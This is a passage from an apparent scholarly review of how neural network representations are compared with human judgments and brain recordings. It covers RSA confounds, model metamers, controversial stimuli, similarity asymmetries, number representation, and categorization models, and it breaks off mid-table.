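Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images from eight categories. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognizing objects. A network that relied on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels matched the monkeys' geometry as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did, provided the patches' positions copied that geometry.

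A confound in real photographs is unlikely to copy a brain's geometry so closely, so Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels without using any brain data. They used only a hierarchy of six categories, putting the pixels for animate things near one edge of the picture and those for inanimate things near the other, with the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. A network trained on these pixels matched recordings from human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normal network did, while a network trained with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Colour or texture could have the same effect as the pixels if it followed the hierarchy, and it may well do so, since dogs probably resemble cats in colour and texture more than they resemble ships.

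These simulations show that a high score can arise from a confound, though Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown this happening in any published study. The pixel networks also cannot classify an ordinary photograph, as real image networks can. But the family-tree result makes agreement on broad categories hard to interpret, including some of the agreement that Mehta and Bonner found with networks trained on eight classes. Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA cannot establish that a network recognizes objects by the mechanism the brain uses.

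### Features that a network computes but hardly represents

A network may compute a feature accurately and still represent it so weakly that it has little effect on the distances between activation patterns. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes small networks trained to report two features of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, A. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on, or (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2. The trained networks reported both features without error on new strings. However, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard feature for only about 5%.

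A layer with two units can show how this affects RSA. One unit is 0 or 3, depending on the easy feature, and the other is 0 or 1, depending on the hard feature. The next layer can read both features without error. Two inputs that differ only in the easy feature are 3 apart, two that differ only in the hard feature are 1 apart, and two that differ in both are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart. Across the six pairs of the four possible inputs, these distances correlate at 0.998 with those in a network that represents only the easy feature, and at −0.44 with those in a network that represents only the hard feature. If both units had the values 0 and 1, both correlations would be 0.50.

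Likewise, trained networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy features. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance made little difference.

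The networks did use their weak representation of the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the activation pattern expected when a feature was absent from the pattern expected when it was present, then added multiples of the difference to the network's activations. This let them reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without affecting its answers about the other feature. Reversing the answers took a smaller change for the hard feature than for the other feature.

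Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Networks learn the easy feature almost at once, and training them on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Hard features can also be computed in more ways, which produce different activation patterns. To detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, a network can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it can check for each of the two acceptable cases. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared. Simpler features do not always dominate. ResNets trained to classify pictures of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster.

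People might also compute the same hard feature through different patterns of brain activity. Researchers often estimate a noise ceiling from how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that this method would treat such differences as noise. A model with only the easy features could then reach the ceiling.

The imbalance may also partly explain why reweighting worked for Peterson and colleagues, since weights can strengthen a feature that a network represents weakly. But flexible fitting makes it harder to tell which network is the right model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) simulated choices from each candidate model in turn. Even with millions of odd-one-out triplets, the fitting procedure identified the model that had generated the choices less than 80% of the time.

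A low score can also be misleading. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four model neurons whose preferred directions are a quarter-turn apart on a circle, tested with four stimuli that are also a quarter-turn apart. The similarity between two stimuli is calculated by multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and adding up the products. If each stimulus points in one neuron's preferred direction, it activates only that neuron, and neighbouring stimuli have a similarity of 0. If all the preferred directions turn by an angle φ, the similarity becomes sin φ · cos φ, which reaches 0.5 at 45°. A linear decoder can recover the direction perfectly in both cases, so two systems can carry the same information and have different geometries.

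### Model metamers

Another way to test a match is to check which differences a network ignores. A program that represented words by counting how often each letter appears would respond identically to "listen" and "silent", so it would not represent words as readers do. Image networks have to ignore some differences, since a dog is still a dog in another pose or another light. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for differences that networks ignore and people do not. They call a stimulus a model metamer of a natural image or sound if the two produce nearly the same activations at some stage of a network. The term comes from research on perception, including colour vision, where physically different lights can look identical.

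To make a metamer of a photograph x₀, Feather and colleagues started with an image x of random noise. A program changed x step by step, while the network stayed fixed, to reduce the normalized distance between f(x) and f(x₀), where f is the network up to the chosen stage. If the activations match at that stage, they match at all later stages, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. The researchers accepted a metamer only if its label agreed and its activations matched the photograph's far better than the activations of two randomly chosen images match each other.

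If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognize its metamers. Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object in each image rather than to tell metamers from photographs, because a network trained only to recognize objects may reasonably ignore details that people can see.

In one experiment, 22 people sorted photographs and metamers from five networks into 16 categories. In another, 21 people did the same for five networks trained on larger datasets. For all ten networks, people recognized fewer metamers from later stages, and with those from the last stages they did little better than chance, which is one in 16. Many of these metamers looked like noise, although the networks still classified them as accurately as the photographs. Two speech networks gave the same result when 20 people tried to identify words from a list of 793. People also had trouble recognizing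 late-stage metamers from image networks trained without category labels.

Three of the first five image networks had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting neural responses. A network can therefore do well on such a benchmark and still ignore differences that are obvious to people.

The metamers that people could recognize tended to be the ones that other networks could recognize. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences between images that its task does not require it to ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Late-layer metamers of single networks were still unrecognizable, but matching one image to several networks, switching between them every few steps, could produce images that looked natural.

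Some changes to a network's training made its metamers easier to recognize. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which summarizes these experiments, reports that adversarial training helped most, but no network fully matched people. Adversarial training exposes a network to images altered slightly to fool it.

A network could pass the metamer test without sharing all of people's invariances. One that discarded no information about the image would pass, because each photograph's only metamer would be the photograph itself.

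### Controversial stimuli

When several networks match people about equally well, researchers can look for stimuli on which the networks disagree and test which network's responses best match people's. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, point out that ordinary images are of little use for this, because accurate classifiers agree on the labels for nearly all of them. They imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Such a network might be more accurate than one that used the same features as people.

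For handwritten digits, they wanted images that model A would confidently call a 7 and not a 3, while model B would do the reverse. They scored each image x by the smallest of four probabilities:

c(x) = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

Suppose model A gives a probability of 0.95 to 7 and 0.10 to 3, and model B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.20 to 7. Each model contributes two numbers, its probability for the digit it favors (0.95 for A and 0.90 for B) and one minus its probability for the digit the other model favors (0.90 for A and 0.80 for B). The score is the lowest of the four, 0.80. A program starts from noise and changes the pixels to raise the score, and Golan and colleagues treated 0.75 as high enough. People cannot agree with both models about such an image, so their answer is evidence against at least one of them.

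Golan and colleagues compared nine models of digit recognition, selecting 20 images for each of the 36 pairs of models. They showed these 720 images and 100 ordinary digits to 30 people, who rated the probability that each image contained each digit. They scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and people's ratings.

When both models were ordinary classifiers, which learn only to assign labels, many of the images looked meaningless to people, which counted against both models. One classifier had also trained on images that were not digits, but it still detected digits where people saw none. When one model was an ordinary classifier and the other was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like, the image almost always showed a recognizable digit, and it was the one the generative model had detected. A generative model with a separate network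 for each digit best explained people's ratings of the digit images, and a hybrid of the two approaches did best for small colour photographs, but no model fully explained the ratings.

The same method can compare representational geometries. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) used people's judgments of how different two faces looked to compare six VGG-16 networks trained on different tasks and datasets. One network matched people's judgments significantly better than all five others, but only on face pairs chosen to make the networks disagree. That network had learned to infer from a picture the settings of the face model that generated it. Another set of pairs, chosen to cover distinct levels of dissimilarity, did not single out a network, even though people's judgments of those pairs were highly reliable.

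*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) applies the idea to text. People saw two sentences and judged which was more probable. The researchers used pairs on which two language models strongly disagreed, which they found in existing text or made by repeatedly modifying natural sentences. This worked for every common type of language model at the time, and the pairs separated models that had seemed equally good at predicting human judgments.

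### Better sampling and partial correlations

Some confounds arise by chance in a small set of stimuli, and better sampling can reduce their influence. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* presents a method that treats both the people and the stimuli as random samples, so that conclusions apply to the populations they came from. However, if roundness and gloss are correlated in the whole population of objects, they will also be correlated in a random sample. Dujmović and colleagues therefore recommend controlled experiments on particular features as well as a wider variety of datasets. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls for studies that manipulate images in ways motivated by theory.

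If a researcher suspects a particular confound, she can use a partial correlation to remove its contribution. She makes a table of dissimilarities based on the confound alone, such as whether two objects belong to the same broad category, and calculates

r(h,n|c) = (r_hn − r_hc·r_nc) / √((1 − r_hc²)(1 − r_nc²)),

where h, n and c are the human, network and category tables. Suppose the human and network tables correlate at 0.6, and the category table correlates at 0.7 with the human table and 0.8 with the network's. The partial correlation is then 0.04/0.43, or about 0.09, so nearly all the agreement was about broad categories.

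Partial correlation works only for confounds that the researcher has thought of and can measure. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can completely remove confounds from natural images, which have too many features to list. Partial correlation can also hide a real similarity if people and the network both represent broad categories and the researcher controls for those categories.

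### Newer networks and unfamiliar stimuli

Images optimized from noise look like nothing in ordinary life, and people also make mistakes about stimuli far from their experience. A network's strange answers to such images may therefore be weak evidence of how it represents familiar objects. Golan and colleagues argue instead that unfamiliar images better reveal the assumptions by which a model generalizes, because many models can learn the right labels for familiar ones.

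The comparison is fairer if it accounts for how difficult the stimuli are for people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) grades distorted images by how much less accurate people are on them than on clear images, then compares people's responses with networks' at each level of difficulty. Vision-language models agreed with people most consistently across the levels. Among image-only networks, vision transformers agreed with people more than convolutional networks did on mildly unfamiliar images, and less on very unfamiliar ones. None came close to the level of agreement between people. Newer networks therefore still show this failure, though less than older ones did.

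*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that vision-language models fail to judge how far a surface slants from the way its polka dots change across the picture, a task that people find easy. The models tended to repeat certain values instead of adjusting their answers to the slant. A simple decoder could recover the slant accurately from the part of the model that processes images, so unfamiliar images do not seem to be the whole explanation. The paper also argues that further training on the images should have largely cured the failures if unfamiliarity were the only problem. It suggests that the language part of the model does not make proper use of the information. If so, testing only the model's answers would underestimate what it represents.

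Metamers and controversial images also test networks more severely than they test people. A program can use a network's activations to find images that expose its weaknesses, but nobody has that kind of access to a human brain. Metamers that people can't recognize are strong evidence that a network ignores differences people notice, but weaker evidence about which features it uses for ordinary photographs, where those differences may never occur. To test which features it uses for photographs, a researcher could photograph matt light bulbs and glossy toy dogs and see whether the network still groups objects as people do.

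## Known regularities of human judgment as tests

Researchers build metamers and controversial images to expose the weaknesses of particular networks. They can also test networks with regularities in human judgment that psychologists discovered long ago, often while arguing about what kind of representation the mind uses. Testing for such a regularity can be more informative than finding a high correlation, because some kinds of representation cannot produce the regularity.

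### Similarity that does not behave like distance

Multidimensional scaling treats dissimilarity as distance on a map. Any distance d must satisfy the metric axioms. The distance from a point to itself is zero. Distance is the same in both directions, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). And a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) (the triangle inequality).

Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments can violate both symmetry and the triangle inequality. People consider North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea. An earlier example from the philosopher William James bears on the triangle inequality. A gas flame is like the moon because both give light, and the moon is like a ball because both are round, but a gas flame is nothing like a ball.

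Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A only) − β·f(B only),

where f measures how much the features matter, and α is larger than β because people attend more to the subject of the comparison. Suppose someone knows ten things about China and four about North Korea, and three are the same. If every feature counts as 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 1.8. The similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 3.5 − 0.1 = −0.6, because China has many features that North Korea lacks.

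### Asteroid, belt and buckle

Word association provides similar evidence on a large scale. Nelson and colleagues gave some 6,000 people cues from a set of about 5,000 and asked for the first word that came to mind. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017) note in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* that more than 85% of the associated pairs are asymmetric, meaning that one word prompts the other at least ten times as often as the reverse. Two words can also have little association even when a third word links them, as "asteroid" and "buckle" do, although "asteroid" often prompts "belt" and "belt" often prompts "buckle".

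This is a problem for any model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, or vector, and measures association by the cosine of the angle between vectors. The cosine is the same in both directions. It also obeys a version of the triangle inequality. If "belt" has a cosine of 0.9 with both "asteroid" and "buckle", it lies 26° from each. "Asteroid" and "buckle" can then be at most 52° apart, so their cosine is at least 0.62.

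Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum used this argument in 2007 against latent semantic analysis, which derives word vectors from the documents in which words occur. They selected triples of words in which the first word prompted people to say the second, and the second prompted them to say the third, with a probability above some threshold. However high they set the threshold, the probability that the first word prompted the third was often close to zero. The vectors could not reproduce this pattern, but a topic model could.

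A topic model represents a word by how probable it is in each of many topics, and calculates the association from one word to another as

P(w₂|w₁) = Σ P(w₂|topic)·P(topic|w₁),

summed over the topics. Suppose there are two equally common topics, astronomy and clothing. "Belt" makes up 1% of the words in each, "buckle" makes up 2% of the words in clothing only, and "asteroid" makes up 0.1% of the words in astronomy only. The association from "asteroid" to "belt" is then 1%, and so is the association from "belt" to "buckle" (half of 2%), but the association from "asteroid" to "buckle" is zero. The model also produces an asymmetry, since the association from "belt" back to "asteroid" is only 0.05%.

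Nematzadeh and colleagues repeated the test with two newer sources of word vectors. Word2Vec is a small neural network that learns to predict words from their neighbours, and GloVe fits vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. To give the vectors a chance of producing asymmetries, they converted them into conditional probabilities:

p(w₂|w₁) = exp(w₁·w₂) / Σⱼ exp(w₁·wⱼ).

The product w₁·w₂ is the same in both directions, but the denominator is a sum over every word in the vocabulary and depends on which word is the cue. The table shows correlations with the human data for models all trained on the same eight million words of school reading.

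| Model | Strength of association | Asymmetry of association | Weak third link, as in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (skip-gram version) | 0.25 | 0.01 | No |
| GloVe | 0.20 | 0.32 | No |
| Topic model | 0.20 | 0.49 | Yes |

Word2Vec predicted the strength of associations best and their asymmetry worst. A researcher who compared the models only on strength would choose the one that misses both the asymmetry and the triangle pattern. GloVe predicted asymmetry better with more text, reaching 0.48 after training on about six billion words, but more text did not produce the triangle pattern in any of the vector models.

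### The same space with a different rule

These tests assume that an association directly reflects a distance. *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics* (Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia, 2011) argues that an association results from a process that operates on memory, so a model of memory should not have to produce it alone. The paper adds a standard rule for choosing among responses, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The rule divides the cue's similarity to a response by the sum of its similarities to all the competing responses.

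"Stork" and "baby" show how this produces an asymmetry. In one of the spaces Jones and colleagues tested, "baby" was the 22nd most similar word to "stork", while "stork" was only the 9,279th most similar word to "baby". The distance between the two words is the same in both directions, but far more words lie within that distance of "baby" than of "stork".

With this rule, two of the three spaces predicted the direction of 38,740 asymmetric associations about as well as the topic model. Latent semantic analysis did no better than chance. However, guessing that people respond with the more common word also matched the topic model approximately, so predicting the direction is not a demanding test of how a model represents meaning.

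Jones and colleagues also doubt that "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle" break the triangle inequality. The inequality only requires the distance between "asteroid" and "buckle" to be no greater than the other two distances combined, so the two words can still be far apart. If the two cosines in the earlier example were 0.7 instead of 0.9, "asteroid" and "buckle" could be at right angles. Two words may also be weakly similar even if nobody produced the association between them. When Jones and colleagues kept only the 80,212 triples in which people had produced all three associations, the third link tended to be stronger when the first two were stronger, with a correlation of 0.42. But this selection excludes cases like "asteroid" and "buckle", which prompted the argument.

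The reply shows that asymmetric behaviour is compatible with a symmetric space. But adding a rule may not be enough for every space, since Nematzadeh and colleagues applied a similar one to Word2Vec and GloVe and still did not find the weak third links. A behavioural signature therefore tests a representation and a process together, as other predictions of a cognitive model do.

### Representations that change with context

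Tversky's argument applies less directly to current language models, which give a word a different vector in each sentence. In *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings*, Rodriguez and Merlo (2020) tested BERT, a masked language model from 2018, on 21 pairs of countries like those Tversky used. They put each pair into sentences such as "North Korea is similar to China", then swapped the countries and compared the cosines. For 16 of the 21 pairs, the cosine was higher when the less prominent country came first, which is the order people prefer. The count was 14 with "is roughly" and 12 with "is essentially". Chance would give 10 or 11, so only "is similar to" gives much evidence of a human-like asymmetry.

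Over a much larger set of words, Rodriguez and Merlo found that BERT's asymmetries did not match human word associations. People usually respond with a word more frequent than the cue (63% of associations), but only 30% of the words nearest to a cue in BERT's space were more frequent than the cue. BERT did violate the triangle inequality, as people seem to. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the inequality applies to three fixed points, and BERT's different vectors for "belt" next to "asteroid" and next to "buckle" bring the number of points to four.

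People's judgments also depend on what else is in view, which was another of Tversky's objections to fixed distances. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The odd one out could be the dog, since the others are vehicles, or the canoe, since the others contain animals. People chose the canoe when they also saw a picture of a deer.

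Born and colleagues modelled such choices by calculating the similarity of images i and j as xᵢᵀA꜀xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are adjusted vectors from an image network and the matrix A꜀ depends on the context image c. The matrix strengthens some directions in the space and weakens others. The model predicted people's choices on new trials up to 15% more accurately than a version without the context. It improved predictions for all six networks they tried, including three that other researchers had tuned to human similarity judgments.

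Born and colleagues add a way to determine which weights to use, which the reweighting by Peterson and colleagues lacked, but they trained it on human choices. Their result is therefore evidence that the networks' features can support context-dependent judgments, but not that the original networks make such judgments. Their similarity measure is still symmetric, and they leave Tversky's asymmetries for later work.

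### Shepard's law of generalization

Shepard, who developed multidimensional scaling, proposed in 1987 that generalization between two stimuli falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them. In suitable units,

s = exp(−d).

When a person or animal has learned that one stimulus has some consequence, s measures how readily they expect the same consequence from another stimulus at distance d. Each additional unit of distance reduces s by the same proportion, about 63%.

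Shepard derived the law from the problem that generalization solves. Suppose a bird has eaten a good berry and finds another of a slightly different colour. Good berries occupy a region of the colour range, but the bird does not know where the region begins or how large it is. If the region has length r and contains the first colour, the chance that it contains a second colour at distance d is 1 − d/r, or zero if d is greater than r. For a region of length 4 and a distance of 1, the chance is 75%.

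The bird has to average this chance over all the sizes the region might have. If the probability density of size r is λ²r·exp(−λr), the average is

∫ from d to ∞ of λ²r·exp(−λr)·(1 − d/r) dr = exp(−λd),

which is exactly exponential. Shepard found that other reasonable assumptions about size gave nearly the same curve. Because the argument concerns the problem and not the brain, it should apply to any system that generalizes well under the same uncertainty, including a neural network.

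Cognitive models often assume the law, as the typicality model described earlier did, and Jones and colleagues note that psychologists usually apply the exponential before using Luce's choice rule. Such models do not test the law, because a test requires an independent measure of distance. Shepard made his maps using only the order of the generalization data, so the map distances did not assume an exponential curve, and he could plot generalization against them to see the curve's shape.

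To run a similar test on a language model, a researcher could teach it an invented property of one animal, measure how readily it extends the property to others, and plot the results against distance. Using distances between activation patterns would assume that they are proportional to psychological distances, which they may not be. For example, if the researcher mistakenly used squared distances D = d², an exponential curve exp(−d) would become exp(−√D), and the model would appear to violate the law. The researcher could avoid this problem by making the map from the order of the model's own responses, as Shepard did with people and animals.

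### The mental number line

People are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are further apart, so they compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2. This is called the distance effect. In the size effect, people compare small numbers faster than large ones the same distance apart, so they compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9. In the ratio effect, people compare two numbers faster as the ratio of the larger to the smaller increases.

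A mental number line with logarithmic spacing would explain all of these effects. The distance between a and b on such a line is log a − log b = log(a/b), which depends only on their ratio. This distance is 2.20 for 1 and 9, 0.69 for 1 and 2, and 0.12 for 8 and 9. But an evenly spaced line would also produce the effects if people's sense of a number became less precise in proportion to its size, so they do not prove that the spacing is logarithmic.

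Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, looked for the effects in four language models, including BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics. They put the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences for different tasks, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three", and recorded the activations for the number. Their linking hypothesis was that people take longer to compare two numbers if the model represents them more similarly.

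BERT and Qwen2.5-Math both showed the distance and ratio effects almost perfectly. The size effect was stable across tasks in BERT, but in Qwen2.5-Math it appeared for numbers "greater than" another and for the next number, and not for numbers "smaller than" another or for the previous number. Hu and colleagues infer that mathematical training leads a model to favour logical structure over general magnitude, which would make its number line less human-like.

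Hu and colleagues also argue that the relations among the numbers stay the same when the task changes, even though the activations change. For most pairs of tasks, the main directions of variation in one task captured less than 20% of the variance in the other. But Procrustes analysis could align the tasks' average patterns with a mismatch of about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when the researchers shuffled the numbers. Any two tasks that keep the numbers in order would probably align better than shuffled numbers, so this is better evidence for a shared order than for shared spacing. In another analysis, the correlations between most tasks were 0.80 to 0.90 after linear transformation. Such correlations can be high by chance when there are many directions to combine, and the researchers wrote only five sentences for each task.

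Studies of larger numbers have found less resemblance to a mental number line. In 2025, Marjieh and colleagues found that models' similarity judgments of numbers mixed numerical distance with the similarity of the digit strings. A standard measure of string similarity is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. The numbers 199 and 200 are neighbours on the number line but have an edit distance of 3, while 100 and 900 are far apart but have an edit distance of 1. Any two different digits from 1 to 9 have an edit distance of 1, so Hu and colleagues could not have detected this mixture with the numbers they used.

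*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models also represent numbers partly by features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A feature with a period of 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, so it carries information about the last digit. Networks of several kinds learned such features, as did older word vectors, but only some arranged them so that a linear classifier could read off the remainder after division. People also know numbers' last digits, which a line of magnitudes does not represent.

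Researchers also disagree about whether the magnitudes themselves are spaced logarithmically. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) describes a 2025 study by AlQuabeh and colleagues that found logarithmic compression in the overall geometry, and another by Zhu and colleagues in which decoders recovered numbers best on a linear scale. The paper argues that both can be right, because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight, so a decoder can recover a number well even though distances across the whole range are compressed.

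### Keeping features with their objects

Performance on visual search tasks indicates how a system combines features. People find a red letter among green ones almost at once, however many green letters there are, an effect called pop-out. Conjunction search, such as finding a red X among green Xs and red Os, is harder and takes longer as the number of letters grows, because neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target. People who see several objects only briefly may report illusory conjunctions, such as a red circle when the display contained a red square and a blue circle.

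Such errors might arise from an overly simple representation. Suppose a system represents a scene by adding the patterns for all the features in it. A red square and a blue circle then give red + square + blue + circle, which is also the sum for a blue square and a red circle. The sum shows which colours and shapes are present but not which colour goes with which shape. A system with a separate pattern for every combination, such as "red square", would avoid the error, but it would need many more patterns and could not reuse what it had learned about red.

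Ku and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 in which Campbell and colleagues found the same signatures in vision-language models. The models found distinctive targets accurately, but their accuracy in conjunction search fell as the number of distractors increased. When describing several objects, they combined features incorrectly, and the potential for interference between features predicted how often they did so. Vision-language models can also count only a limited number of objects reliably, similar to the limit of about four that people can count at a glance.

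Ku and colleagues conclude that both people and the models reuse features across objects and suffer interference when they process many objects at once. Errors were linked to feature overlap, which supports this conclusion better than a general decline with more objects would, because almost any system does worse on crowded pictures. But any system that reuses features and processes objects in parallel could have this interference, so the result does not show that people and models represent the features themselves in the same way.

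The models' errors resemble those of people who have no time to look carefully. Given time, people can attend to objects one by one and count well past four. The models in these experiments are now two years old, and newer models that reason before answering may do something similar. Tests of current models would need to compare brief answers with extended reasoning. If extended reasoning removed the errors, the models would resemble people in this way too.

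### A signature of training on text

Some signatures come from a theory of the network instead of a theory of people. For example, GPT-4 counts 30 letters more accurately than 29, as described earlier, which McCoy and colleagues predicted in 2024 from its training on text. Ku and colleagues report another test by McCoy's group, in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words, although the same procedure solves both.

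Bayes' rule explains why training to predict text might have this effect:

P(answer|prompt) ∝ P(prompt|answer)·P(answer).

The last term is the probability of the answer before the system has seen the prompt. Suppose a model counts a list of 29 items, and its imperfect count favours 29 over 30 by three to one, but "30" is ten times as common in text. The odds are then ten to three in favour of 30, so the model would give the wrong answer with 77% probability. If its count favoured 29 by a thousand to one, the frequency of "30" would hardly matter. The effect should therefore be smaller in models that count more reliably, so we can't infer its size in current models from GPT-4's 2024 scores.

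The frequency of the answers is a possible confound in comparisons with people. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* cites a 2022 finding by Razeghi and colleagues that the frequency of terms in a model's training text strongly predicted its accuracy in numerical reasoning. Small numbers are more common than large ones, so frequency alone might make a model seem to have a size effect. A researcher could test this by comparing small and large numbers that occur equally often in text.

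People are more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, although validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Ku and colleagues note that language models share this bias. People and models may both be relying on what is usually true, or the models may favour believable conclusions because they are more probable as text. The shared bias is consistent with both explanations, but they predict different results for conclusions that people believe but seldom write down.

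### Reasoning length and response time

Many regularities of human judgment are differences in response time, which have had no obvious counterpart in neural networks. A language model usually does the same amount of computation for each word it produces, whether the question is easy or hard. Reasoning models offer a possible counterpart because they write out intermediate steps before answering and can write more when a problem is harder. De Varda and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that these models also write more on problems that take people longer.

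Shah and colleagues call this process-trace linking and give several reasons for caution. The intermediate text may not reveal how the model reached its answer. A model can generate a justification for an answer that is already determined, and its activations sometimes contain information about the answer before the written reasoning begins. The text's length also depends on the model's usual style and on formatting instructions. They add that a difference in length, like a difference in response time, need not come from the mechanism the researcher has in mind.

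Difficulty is also a confound. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes more steps than multiplying two one-digit numbers, for a person or for any program that uses the school method. The number of steps alone could therefore produce a correlation between reasoning length and human response time across such problems. The number effects would be a stricter test. People take longer to decide which is larger of 8 and 9 than of 1 and 9, although the decision takes no more logical steps. If a model's reasoning were also longer for 8 and 9, the number of steps could not explain the match.

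A researcher can also compare the same model with and without written reasoning. Ku and colleagues describe three tasks that people do worse on when they think in words: recognizing faces, judging strings from an artificial grammar, and learning categories with exceptions. Language models also did worse on versions of these tasks when prompted to reason step by step. This is stronger evidence that the written reasoning affects the answer than a correlation with its length would be. But verbal thinking may hurt people and models for different reasons. For example, words may describe faces poorly, while a model may spend its reasoning looking for a simple rule that the exceptions break.

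## Human categorization models run on network representations

A cognitive model keeps its representation separate from its process, so researchers can combine a network's representation with a process from a theory of human categorization and test how well the combination predicts the categories people choose for pictures. They can compare representations by keeping the process and changing the network, or compare theories by keeping the network and changing the process. This design tests a representation through its use, because the representation has to place pictures that people confuse where a human-like process would confuse them too.

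### Prototypes, exemplars and the choice rule

The two main candidates for how people categorize are prototype and exemplar models. With Shepard's exponential, an item's similarity to a category is S = exp(−c·d) in a prototype model, where d is the item's distance from the category's average, and S = Σ exp(−c·dⱼ) in an exemplar model, where dⱼ is its distance from remembered member j.

The Luce–Shepard choice rule then gives the probability that a person puts item y in category A:

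P(A|y) = S(y, A)^γ / Σ S(y, K)^γ,

where the sum covers every category K on offer. This is Luce's rule with an added exponent. When γ is 0 the person guesses, and as γ grows the person chooses the most similar category more consistently.

Suppose the items lie on a line, with the new item at 0. Category A has members at 0.5 and 3.5, and category B has two members at −1.5. Let c and γ both be 1.

- In the exemplar model, A's similarity is exp(−0.5) + exp(−3.5) = 0.637 and B's is 2·exp(−1.5) = 0.446. The probability of A is 0.637/1.083 = 0.59.
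- In the prototype model, A's average is at 2 and B's is at −1.5, so the similarities are exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−1.5) = 0.223. The probability of A is 0.135/0.358 = 0.38.

The models make different predictions because one member of category A is very close to the new item. The exemplar model bases its prediction almost entirely on that member, while the prototype model averages it with a distant one.

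Real items vary on many dimensions, and some matter more than others for a given decision. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, the standard exemplar model since 1986, therefore gives each dimension k an attention weight wₖ:

d(x, y) = √( Σ wₖ(xₖ − yₖ)² ).

The weights are positive and sum to 1. Suppose a person is telling birds from planes, and a new picture differs from a remembered bird by 3 units in background colour and not at all in shape. With equal weights, the distance is √(0.5 × 9) = 2.1, and the similarity is 0.12. If the person gives background a weight of 0.1, the distance falls to 0.95 and the similarity rises to 0.39.

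### Half a million judgments of small photographs

*Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) applied this design on a large scale. The study used 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a computer-vision dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten categories: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. About 2,570 people saw enlarged versions online, and each sorted 200 of them as quickly and accurately as possible. Their 511,400 choices, about 51 for each image, make up the CIFAR-10H dataset. People were right 95% of the time and agreed unanimously on about a third of the images. Most of their confusions were between dogs and cats, horses and deer, or automobiles and trucks.

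The researchers compared five representations of each image. The simplest was the raw pixels. The second was a hand-designed summary of the directions of edges in each part of the image (histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG). The third came from BiGAN, a network trained without category labels to generate images. The last two were the activations just before the output in AlexNet and DenseNet, classifiers trained on other labeled CIFAR-10 photographs. AlexNet classified 82% of the test images correctly and DenseNet 93%.

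Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) ran several categorization models on each representation. Their preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, reports 1,024 features for AlexNet and 456 for DenseNet. The number of features determines how many parameters each model had to fit to the human choices.

| Model | What the researchers fitted to human choices | Fitted numbers with DenseNet |
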